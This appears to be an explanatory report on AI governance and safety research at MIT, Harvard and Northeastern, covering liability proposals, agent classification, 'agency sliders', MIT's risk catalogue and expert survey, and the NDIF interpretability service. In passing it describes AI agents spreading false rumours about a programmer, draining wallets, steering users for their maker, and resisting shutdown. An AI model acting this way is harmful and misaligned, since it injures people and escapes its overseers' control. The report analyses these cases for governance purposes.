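# AI safety and governance research at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern

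## What do the three universities study, and what rules for AI have they proposed?

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard University and Northeastern University, in the Boston area, study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI), how AI models work internally, and what the law should require of the people who build and use them.

At MIT, the FutureTech group under Neil Thompson keeps a catalogue of AI risks and surveys experts about them. The physicist Max Tegmark leads a group that tries to explain models well enough to prove how they will behave. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation outside MIT. In that role, he gave US senators five policy recommendations in *AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023). MIT's own policy briefs on AI come from the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, which opened in 2019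 and received $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society grew out of the law school. The center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025) dates its founding to 1996, when the internet's effect on society was still a niche subject. It added Klein to its name in 2016 after a $15 million gift from Michael Klein, a law school alumnus. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence in brains and machines, was founded in 2021 with a $500 million pledge from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. At Northeastern, David Bau's laboratory leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets outside scientists run experiments inside large models.

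Most of this research concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can predict and produce text. Training sets the network's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that normally stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine both its parameters and its activations. A closed model is available only through its owner's service, and outsiders generally see only its input and output text. Interpretability is the study of how a model computes its output from its input.

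### MIT's 2023 framework

In the College's main statement on AI law, *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (November 2023), Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston advised the United States to start from its existing laws and agencies. Huttenlocher was the College's dean, Ozdaglar its deputy dean and Goldston the director of MIT's Washington office.

The brief proposes that if the law regulates an activity when a person does it, the same law should apply when AI does it, and the same agency should enforce it. Legislators have already singled out medicine, hiring, finance and legal practice as areas where mistakes can do serious harm, so extending those rules covers many of the riskier uses of AI without a new list. It also stops a company from avoiding a rule by having software do the work. The brief contrasts this approach with that of the European Union, which was then writing new laws specifically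 for AI. In MIT's announcement of the brief, Huttenlocher conceded that existing rules might not be "sufficient" but called them the practical place to begin.

The rule is not enough in two cases. Some laws depend on intent, which the authors thought AI did not have, although its developers and users might. AI can also do some things on a scale that people never could, such as faking realistic video or watching a whole population. For these uses, the authors wanted stricter rules than those for humans, including compulsory labels on AI-made images that both people and machines can detect.

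The rest of the scheme depends on requiring providers to state what an AI system is for before it is deployed. Without that statement, it is hard to know which agency's rules apply, what an auditor should test, or whether a customer has misused the product. Regulators could prescribe the form of the statement, or courts could decide case by case what counts as adequate. The authors thought the second approach would be more flexible, but only if customers can make demands of providers and enforce their contracts.

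Liability depends on the stated purpose. The brief calls for the law to clarify what counts as a "fork in the toaster" situation, in which the user is at fault for doing something plainly irresponsible with a sound product. In most cases the provider is liable unless it can prove that the user should have known better and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse. When one company builds on another's model, which the brief calls an "AI stack", the company selling the finished service is mainly responsible, but the maker of a component may share responsibility if the component did not perform as promised.

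Suppose a company builds a diagnostic tool for clinics on top of somebody else's general-purpose model, and declares that the tool helps clinicians assess rashes in adults. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee it, because the proposal leaves medical diagnosis with that agency. An auditor might test the tool before launch, but a good score would mean little if the test photographs came from patients unlike those the clinics see. If the tool misreads an adult's rash, the company is liable, and the maker of the underlying model may share the liability if it had guaranteed better performance. If a clinician uses the tool on an infant, the company avoids liability only by meeting both conditions. The second is hard to meet because anyone selling to clinics can foresee that some patients will be infants. The company would need an age check, or at least a warning that clinicians actually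 notice, and pages of small print would not count.

This approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A patient can type the same question into ChatGPT, whose maker never sold a diagnostic tool. Huttenlocher and colleagues accepted that such a maker cannot list every intended use. They suggested that government could make it declare whether particular uses are intended (their example is medical advice), require guardrails against unintended uses, and order monitoring after release, as it does with drugs. Courts could add heavier liability for uses that the maker should have foreseen but neither blocked nor warned about. These measures are sensible, but they give up one advantage of the approach, which was that nobody had to draw up a list of uses.

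Audits can be rigged to hide a fault or to invent one, so the paper called for public standards on what an audit is meant to discover and which data it should use. It cited the nonprofit board that oversees the auditors of American public companies as one model. Courts could treat a provider more severely if its system failed without a proper audit. A new federal agency might handle whatever existing agencies and audits could not cover. Its scope would be as narrow as possible, and its technical staff could advise other regulators. The paper also expressed doubt that any system would ever fully and accurately explain its own conclusions. It proposed instead to place more legal demands on systems that are harder to interpret, which would give interpretability research a direct use in law.

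MIT's *AI Policy Briefs* lists four shorter companions to the framework, on large language models, AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, labels for AI-generated content, and AI in schools.

### Who answers for an AI agent

Every step of the MIT scheme assumes that a court can find a provider and a user. AI agents make that assumption harder to rely on. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting in the world with little specific direction. It may send messages, change files or spend money. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, relies on a link between a human decision and the damage, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* objects that agents can produce results nobody programmed or anticipated.

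The Berkman Klein Center has moved towards this problem since 2025. That summer it appointed Alex Pascal, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, as executive director. Josh Joseph, an engineer with an MIT doctorate, became its first Chief AI Scientist, with the job of building up AI research inside the Center, according to its profile *Josh Joseph*. The Center also closed its three-year Institute for Rebooting Social Media. Pascal's general view is close to MIT's. In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, he argued that governments should treat AI much as they treat other products and concentrate on incentives and accountability, but he made an exception for "truly autonomous AI agents", which worried him.

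Two of the Center's affiliates, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), argue in *AI and Liability* that Google should be held responsible as the publisher of the AI summaries in its search results. They start from a German ruling that Google is liable for these summaries. Google had argued that users can check the summaries for themselves. The law has long held publishers, such as newspapers, responsible for what they publish, but has not held carriers, such as telephone companies, responsible for what they transmit. Schneier and Sanders consider Google a publisher because its AI summaries rewrite other people's words, while a traditional search engine only points to them.

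They then extend the argument to AI agents. A company that hires a human writer is liable for that writer's errors, and a company whose human representative signs a contract is bound by it. They argue that replacing the human with software should change neither rule, because "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing staff with machines, since the companies would escape blame for what the machines did. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a discount its chatbot had promised a passenger by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the airline lost.

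The obvious objection to full liability is its cost to companies. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which Google's summaries were wrong about 10% of the time, and calculate that this means 16,000 faulty summaries a second, assuming that every search produces a summary. They admit that full liability might make AI lawyers or doctors unprofitable, but they accept this because the law does not have to accommodate untrustworthy systems, just as it does not accommodate untrustworthy people.

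This argument answers a company that wants a subsidy, but it is a weaker answer to a person who cannot afford a lawyer and would have been better off with a fallible machine than with nothing. AI companies could also use the comparison with human professionals in their own defense, since malpractice law punishes a doctor only for falling below a standard of care, not for every wrong answer. To treat AI the same way, courts will need a standard of care for software, and the essay does not supply one.

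### Agents without owners

A rule that the deployer pays doesn't help when nobody can identify the deployer. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a Harvard law lecturer and adviser to the Center, described a way to classify agents that he developed with Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, the Center's faculty director. It rates each agent on how dangerous it is and on how "domesticated" it is, meaning how firmly it is tied to a responsible party.

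| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pitbull: military AI | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Existing law covers cases where the victim can sue the agent's owner. Weinstock sees two ways an agent could leave the victim with no owner to sue. Agents may direct other agents through so many layers that nobody can connect the harm to a person, or somebody may start an agent, forget about it, and leave it running.

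Zittrain had raised this in the Atlantic essay *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (2024) and then at more length in a podcast interview, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja's *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024). He finds an agent more worrying the more it chooses its own means to a broad goal, the more it can act outside the chat window, and the longer it runs without anyone's attention. The harm need not involve malice or even clever software. Zittrain's example is a used book whose price reached about $2.4 million on Amazon. One seller's program seemed to set its price at 99% of a rival's, while the rival's program set its price roughly 30% above the first seller's. Each rule made sense for the seller who wrote it, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.29 each full round, enough to take a $20 book past $2 million in fewer than fifty rounds.

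He proposed three remedies. The first, which draws on work with the legal scholar Jack Balkin, is to give agents the duties of a human representative, so that an assistant on your phone would not be allowed to quietly steer you towards whoever pays its maker. The second is to give each agent a maximum number of steps, after which it would stop until a human revived it. This idea comes from internet routing, where each packet of data has a limit on the number of hops it may make, and routers discard packets that reach the limit so that lost ones don't circulate for ever. The third is to put a label on an agent's network traffic, like a licence plate, that would let the authorities trace the person behind the agent without making that person's name public.

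People who mean harm will not volunteer to label their AI agents. Zittrain proposes making labels attractive to everyone else by capping the liability of those who use them, so that an agent without one stands out. Weinstock similarly imagines a bank's website turning away any agent that lacks the equivalent of a dog collar. This could work for sites that screen their visitors, as banks do, but it would do little about an agent that only needs to post rumours on an open forum. The cap would also leave victims to bear any loss above it, which is what Schneier and Sanders want to prevent.

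Weinstock also suggests that the law may one day need to let AI systems sue and be sued, as corporations can. This idea is contested. *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), an essay on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let AI agents own and manage corporations, as well as US state bills that would bar AI from legal personhood. It also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that a court cannot fine an entity that has no money or imprison one that has no body. A corporation, by contrast, has assets and human directors. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article from outside the Center, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make decisions very quickly and in ways people cannot interpret.

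### Turning agency down

If the law is hard to apply to an AI agent after it has caused harm, one alternative is to limit its agency beforehand. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) proposed measuring a system's agency separately from its intelligence, along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system holds to its own preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without checking with a human. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

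The measurement would use probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. The method comes from TalkTuner, a Harvard dashboard that shows and adjusts what a chatbot has inferred about its user. For each dimension, an operator picks a target between −1 and 1. One probe supplies a direction *v* in the space of activations, and the system shifts the activations *h* along it at chosen layers of the network:

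*h* ← *h* + *αv*

A second probe measures the result, and a controller adjusts the strength *α* until the measurement matches the target. Setting *α* to 1 moves the second probe's score by one standard deviation on a reference set of tasks, which is meant to make the scale comparable between models. Boddy and Joseph call the controls "agency sliders".

They argue that regulators could use such a scale to require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, and to set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for agents that score high on it. Governments could also set an absolute ceiling, like the thresholds for nuclear material.

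Boddy and Joseph ran no experiments, and they write that their proposal still needs empirical validation. Their work doesn't establish whether the three dimensions exist as separate directions inside a model, or whether turning one down leaves the model's competence intact. The controller also depends on a probe's reading. If the probe responds to something that merely accompanies persistence, such as a confident tone, the controller will change the reading but may not change the behaviour. Regulators would also need access to activations, which for closed models requires the owner's cooperation. The settings would be hard to choose as well. For example, the paper recommends high persistence for agents that run critical infrastructure, for the sake of reliability, yet resistance to shutdown is among the dangers that prompted the proposal.

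Joseph (2026) described two projects that continued this work. One is on measuring and controlling agency, and the other is on detecting changes in a model's loyalty, meaning whether it follows the user's instruction or one that its maker trained into it. A reliable test for such changes would provide a way to enforce Zittrain's proposed duty of loyalty.

The Center has also published on chatbots for young people. Zittrain and Joseph argued in a letter, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (2026), that providers should make minors choose the chatbot's role at the start of each conversation. Another letter in the exchange, which Issues in Science and Technology published under the same title, called for outright limits on design and deployment instead of guardrails. In July 2026 the Center announced a research initiative on AI and youth safety.

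Much of the Center's other work consists of events. In February 2026, it held a closed workshop on AI agents. Participants discussed whether standards for identifying agents should come from industry, regulators or the kind of collaboration that produced the internet's protocols, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026). The Center held a second workshop in March, alongside a series of public talks on AI governance. These events brought people together to raise questions, and should not count as findings.

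There is little evidence that this work has influenced government. In its account of 2025, the Berkman Klein Center says it took its work to the Massachusetts State House, but it names no resulting law. MIT's list of briefs doesn't include any resulting statutes or agency rules either. The most concrete sign of influence involves the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette that he, Zittrain and Joseph gave detailed comments on it, but he didn't say what Anthropic changed as a result.

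## Which AI risks matter most, according to MIT's catalogue and expert survey?

MIT's FutureTech group has tried to rank the risks from AI, first by cataloguing those that other authors have described and then by asking specialists how bad each kind could get by 2030. The specialists gave the highest odds of catastrophe, about one in five each, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities and to people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Those odds are averages of opinion, and the survey defines "catastrophic" more broadly than the word suggests.

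### Building the catalogue

People who write about AI risk often use one word for several problems. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or a government spying on its citizens. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects existing lists of AI risks into one public database to reduce this confusion. It includes only English-language documents that propose their own classification of AI risks, and excludes those limited to a single sector or kind of risk.

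In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven servers for unpublished papers. Together with citation searches and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 distinct records, too many to read. Two reviewers therefore used ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions. After each reviewer labelled a random sample, the program put the records most likely to be relevant first, updating the order as the reviewer worked. One condition for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. The team screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread.

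The reviewers may have missed useful documents among the records they didn't read. They had four key papers that they knew should turn up, and the first ranking model put one of them several thousand places down. A second model brought it up within the first two records, and the reviewers also rechecked records they had rejected. These checks offer less reassurance about papers nobody knew to look for. Of the 91 documents that the team then assessed in full, 43 qualified. The database search had found only 21 of these, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts.

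Five authors copied the risks from these documents, keeping the original wording. The first version, released in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 documents. Three updates added 13, 9 and 9 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The version published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team chose the 31 added documents from 122 that were recommended to it, so the risks added since 2024 depend partly on who made recommendations.

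The catalogue's 1,725 entries include repeats of the same risks. Close to a hundred concern unfair discrimination, because 63% of the documents list it. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote three of the 74 documents, and the catalogue counts their categories each time.

### Sorting each risk twice

Slattery and colleagues sort the entries under two taxonomies, or schemes of defined categories. The causal taxonomy records how the original authors thought a risk would come about:

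- Entity: does a decision or action by a human cause the risk, or one by an AI system?
- Intent: is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional)?
- Timing: does the risk occur before deployment, meaning before end users have the system, or after it?

Each question also has the answer "other", for risks that involve both options or don't specify either.

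The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Documents covering the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 67% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 47% |
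| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 78% |

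The team adapted its scheme for causes from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and its scheme for domains from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. It tried to code the risks with these, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated the process. Weidinger's taxonomy covered only language models, and the risks that most often did not fit were failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems, and races between developers.

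One entry in the database describes the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need. It fits under environmental harm, whose definition mentions the energy use of data centers and the materials in AI hardware. Slattery and colleagues give its timing as "other" because the harm occurs both before and after deployment. The entity causing the harm is harder to classify, because the machines use the electricity but people decided to build them. Intent is also harder, because the pollution is unwanted but expected, and the definition of "intentional" depends on what is expected. Across all the entries on environmental harm, the coders named AI as the cause in 46% and humans in 29%. They called 67% unintentional and 10% intentional.

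Judgment calls like these matter because a single person coded each risk, consulting the team when needed. The coders also had to put every risk into one subdomain, even AI-written disinformation, which could belong to either misinformation or misuse. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. Until somebody does, small differences between categories deserve little weight.

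### What authors write about

About 62% of the coded risks occur after deployment and 13% before it. The rest occur at both stages or have no specified timing. Authors attribute slightly more risks to AI systems (42%) than to humans (38%). The most common combination, at 18%, is a person deliberately causing harm with a deployed system.

On average, the documents cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7% of documents. Zittrain's runaway book price is a small example, since neither seller's pricing program would have caused it alone. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could suffer harm, appears in two documents (3%).

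All these percentages measure how much attention authors give to different risks. The database does not estimate likelihood or severity, so the 62% does not mean that most harm will happen after release. Authors may neglect a risk because it is new or because they think it improbable. Slattery and colleagues are mostly careful about this distinction, but they also suggest that regulators could address the human-caused share of risks through training requirements and the AI-caused share through technical standards. The shares are a poor guide to how much effort each kind of risk deserves.

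The catalogue is more useful as a checklist and a common vocabulary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, offers an older version of MIT's taxonomies, with 23 subdomains, for labelling its incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, lists other organisations that have used the catalogue to build a framework of controls, open-source risk software and a governance toolkit.

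The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maintains three companion databases. The first classifies reported incidents by cause, type of harm and severity. The second collects measures for reducing risk, but being listed there is not evidence that a measure works. The third maps laws and policy documents to the risks they address. A prototype website, the AI Risk Navigator, connects the databases.

### Asking 272 experts

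For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about which risks are worst. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and other people's comments, with summaries written by AI. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

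For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. One expert on unfair discrimination, for example, put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The published probabilities are averages across the experts.

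"Catastrophic" had a definition for each of ten areas of harm:

| Area | Catastrophic level |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | Collapse across a continent or the world, such as several countries without power |
| Property | Destruction costing $100 billion or more |
| Finance | Economic collapse, with losses of $100 billion or more |
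| Environment | Devastation across a continent, up to global ecological collapse |
| Toxic or malicious content | Breakdown of society, up to a global breakdown of truth and trust |
| Differential treatment | Systemic oppression on a global scale |
| Human and civil rights | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe affecting millions across continents |
| Democratic norms | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that nobody can dislodge |
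| Privacy | A total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by late 2030. The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
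| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do things such as deceive people, design weapons, hack computers or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only people deliberately using AI for those purposes. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both. The order of the top five risks means little because their average severity scores all lie between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so they show how much an average depends on which experts took part, not how likely the panel is to be right.

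With pragmatic mitigations, every risk became less severe, but none fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert said the risk of power centralisation stays high because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which technical safeguards cannot change. The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of raters.

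Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor people's answers. Each expert may therefore have imagined a different set of policies, so the improvement cannot be credited to any particular one. The experts also disagreed on priorities. All of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth for severity.

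### How far to trust the probabilities

In estimating the 21.5% chance of catastrophe, an expert could have been thinking of either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. The scale puts the two on the same level, as though each death cost $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. During testing they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. This left a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels, and a $50 billion loss falls into it.

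Some panellists had trouble with the scale too. One wrote that cost-effective measures would struggle to keep the damage from AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, so panellists would call it a catastrophe only if they summed the years. Another asked whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The panellist's example was a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative was an expensive test that their insurance would not cover, it is unclear how much harm the formula did.

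The choice of experts probably pushed the numbers up. Some participants nominated themselves through a public form, and 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer may be unusually worried, especially about their own specialty. They also cite research showing that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They reply that generalists don't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to use specialists to compare the risks, but it doesn't make the absolute percentages more reliable.

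Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, as about 800 million deaths instead of one million. The two sets of estimates therefore don't conflict. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is weak support because it allows a tenfold difference. The question they cite, from the forecasting site Metaculus, also uses a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

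Adding the 18 probabilities together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk alone. The panel did not estimate this combined chance, and the categories overlap, so the same disaster could count under several of them.

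Saeri and colleagues nevertheless argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for managing risk. The guidelines they cite come from US agencies responsible for dams. Engineers can check a dam against the record of other dams, but several of the AI risks have no comparable history, and the panel disagreed most about these. The comparison is still somewhat persuasive, because even if the estimates were several times too high, few dam operators would accept the actual risks.

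### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated seven groups on two five-point scales, vulnerability and responsibility. Vulnerability combined a group's exposure to AI with how much it would suffer if AI caused harm. Responsibility combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

For nearly every risk, the experts considered AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as a loan applicant whom a bank's software turns down, the most vulnerable groups. Both had median scores of 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Affected stakeholders mostly scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. The highest scores for responsibility, again 4 or 5, went to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among industries, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

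Such a gap is normal in other industries. Passengers suffer when an aircraft fails, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing failures, and binding standards and liability give them reasons to do it well. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI has few comparable incentives. A developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself, while everyone shares the benefit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that AI needs stronger mitigations, enforced rules and, for some risks, international coordination.

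The ratings are consistent with that conclusion, but the survey had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost. Some panellists also disagreed about who should be responsible for harm. One argued that users should bear more of the responsibility, because a knife manufacturer held responsible for stabbings would make only blunt knives. MIT's "fork in the toaster" rule is meant to set the legal boundary between users' and makers' responsibility. Saeri and colleagues think the panellists' disagreement is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

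Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 authors list the bank as their affiliation. The bank has a stake in the subject, since the panel placed the main responsibility on AI developers and governance bodies, not on the businesses that deploy AI. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data, which they have published.

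## How can outside scientists examine the inside of large AI models?

Few universities have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, even though anyone can download them. David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to deal with this problem, and Bau has proposed extending the design to closed models. At Harvard, Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues have used a model's activations to show chatbot users what the model infers about them.

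### The models that researchers were studying

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, measured how far interpretability research lagged behind the models of its day. They took 184 papers cited in a 2024 review, all on the internals of open-weight models, and looked up how the largest model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects where guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models scoring below 40%, though much better open-weight models came out during that period. The gap in size also grew, with the median newly released open-weight model going from 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in 2019 and 2020 to 10.3 times as large by 2024.

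Cost plausibly explains part of the gap in the survey, but the survey doesn't prove this, since small models are also quicker to experiment on. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. That much memory requires several machines, and a scientist who wants to experiment on the model must also write the code that splits it between them.

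### How an experiment reaches the model

The Northeastern team's answer combines a free programming library, NNsight, with NDIF, which keeps large models running for researchers to share.

A model runs as a sequence of operations, each of which takes in numbers and passes others on. With the NNsight library, a researcher writes extra operations and specifies where they attach to the model's own. The library records them as an "intervention graph". Connections called getters carry activations from the model to the researcher's operations, and setters carry the results back. The graph cannot contain loops, so an experiment can't change an early step using a value that depends on that step.

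NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. NDIF runs the researcher's operations between the model's own and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The researcher's computer needs only an outline of the model's structure, not its parameters.

One example in the paper uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher chooses neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in the layer that the code labels 16. Each neuron is one of thousands of numbers that the layer computes. A setter changes these three to 10 at the last word of the prompt, just before the layer combines its neurons into an output. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered values. A getter reads the model's final scores for every possible next word, and NDIF returns them. The change flips the model's answer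 from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes three lines of code. The example demonstrates the software on one prompt, and showing that these neurons have anything to do with falsehood in general would require many more prompts.

A more common experiment is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In the paper's version, the model reads one sentence about the city where the Louvre is and another about the city where the Colosseum is. Copying the activations for "Colosseum" over those for "Louvre" at an early layer changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome. This suggests that the copied activations carry the information about which landmark the sentence is about.

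The graph format also makes sharing safer. Garçon, a tool Anthropic built for its own staff, runs any code a researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only graphs of known operations and leaves the original parameters untouched, which lets many users take turns on one copy.

### Is it faster?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with the usual arrangement, in which a researcher reserves a supercomputer node and loads the model there. They timed the loading of models from OPT, an older open-weight family from Meta, and then one round of activation patching on 32 examples.

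| Model | Loading, own node | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own node | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| OPT, 66 billion parameters | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

The paper says that NDIF improves running times for models of 3 billion parameters and more, but this is true only if loading time is included. Patching took longer on NDIF at every model size because the request and results had to travel over a network. For Llama-3.1-70B, NDIF cuts loading time by about 43 seconds but adds about 0.4 seconds per round of patching, so someone with a suitable node would finish sooner on that node if they needed more than roughly 115 rounds. NNsight can reduce the delay by bundling many rounds into one request, but sharing NDIF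 with more users increases it. When the team simulated up to 100 simultaneous users, the median wait grew roughly in proportion to their number. NDIF therefore mainly benefits people who have no such node, and a few extra seconds hardly matter to them.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. The two performed about equally when only running a model. NDIF was much faster for activation patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back, while NDIF edits them where they are.

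### Money, machines and users

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for most of this. It announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern in 2024. HigherGov's grant record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows $6.2 million committed by August 2025 and an end date of April 2028. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois provides the computing. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service used 32 GPUs there in mid-2026, including eight H200s, a recent type.

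That is a small machine by industry standards, which limits the models NDIF can offer. In mid-2026 NDIF kept the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 ready for immediate use. It kept Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on standby. Use is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded computing to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator. People who don't write code can run experiments through a website, Workbench. *eDIF* (2025), a feasibility study for a similar service in Europe, drew on technical advice from Bau's team.

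NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online forum. The paper count is weak evidence of demand for the shared machines, because anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

### What a model does with a story

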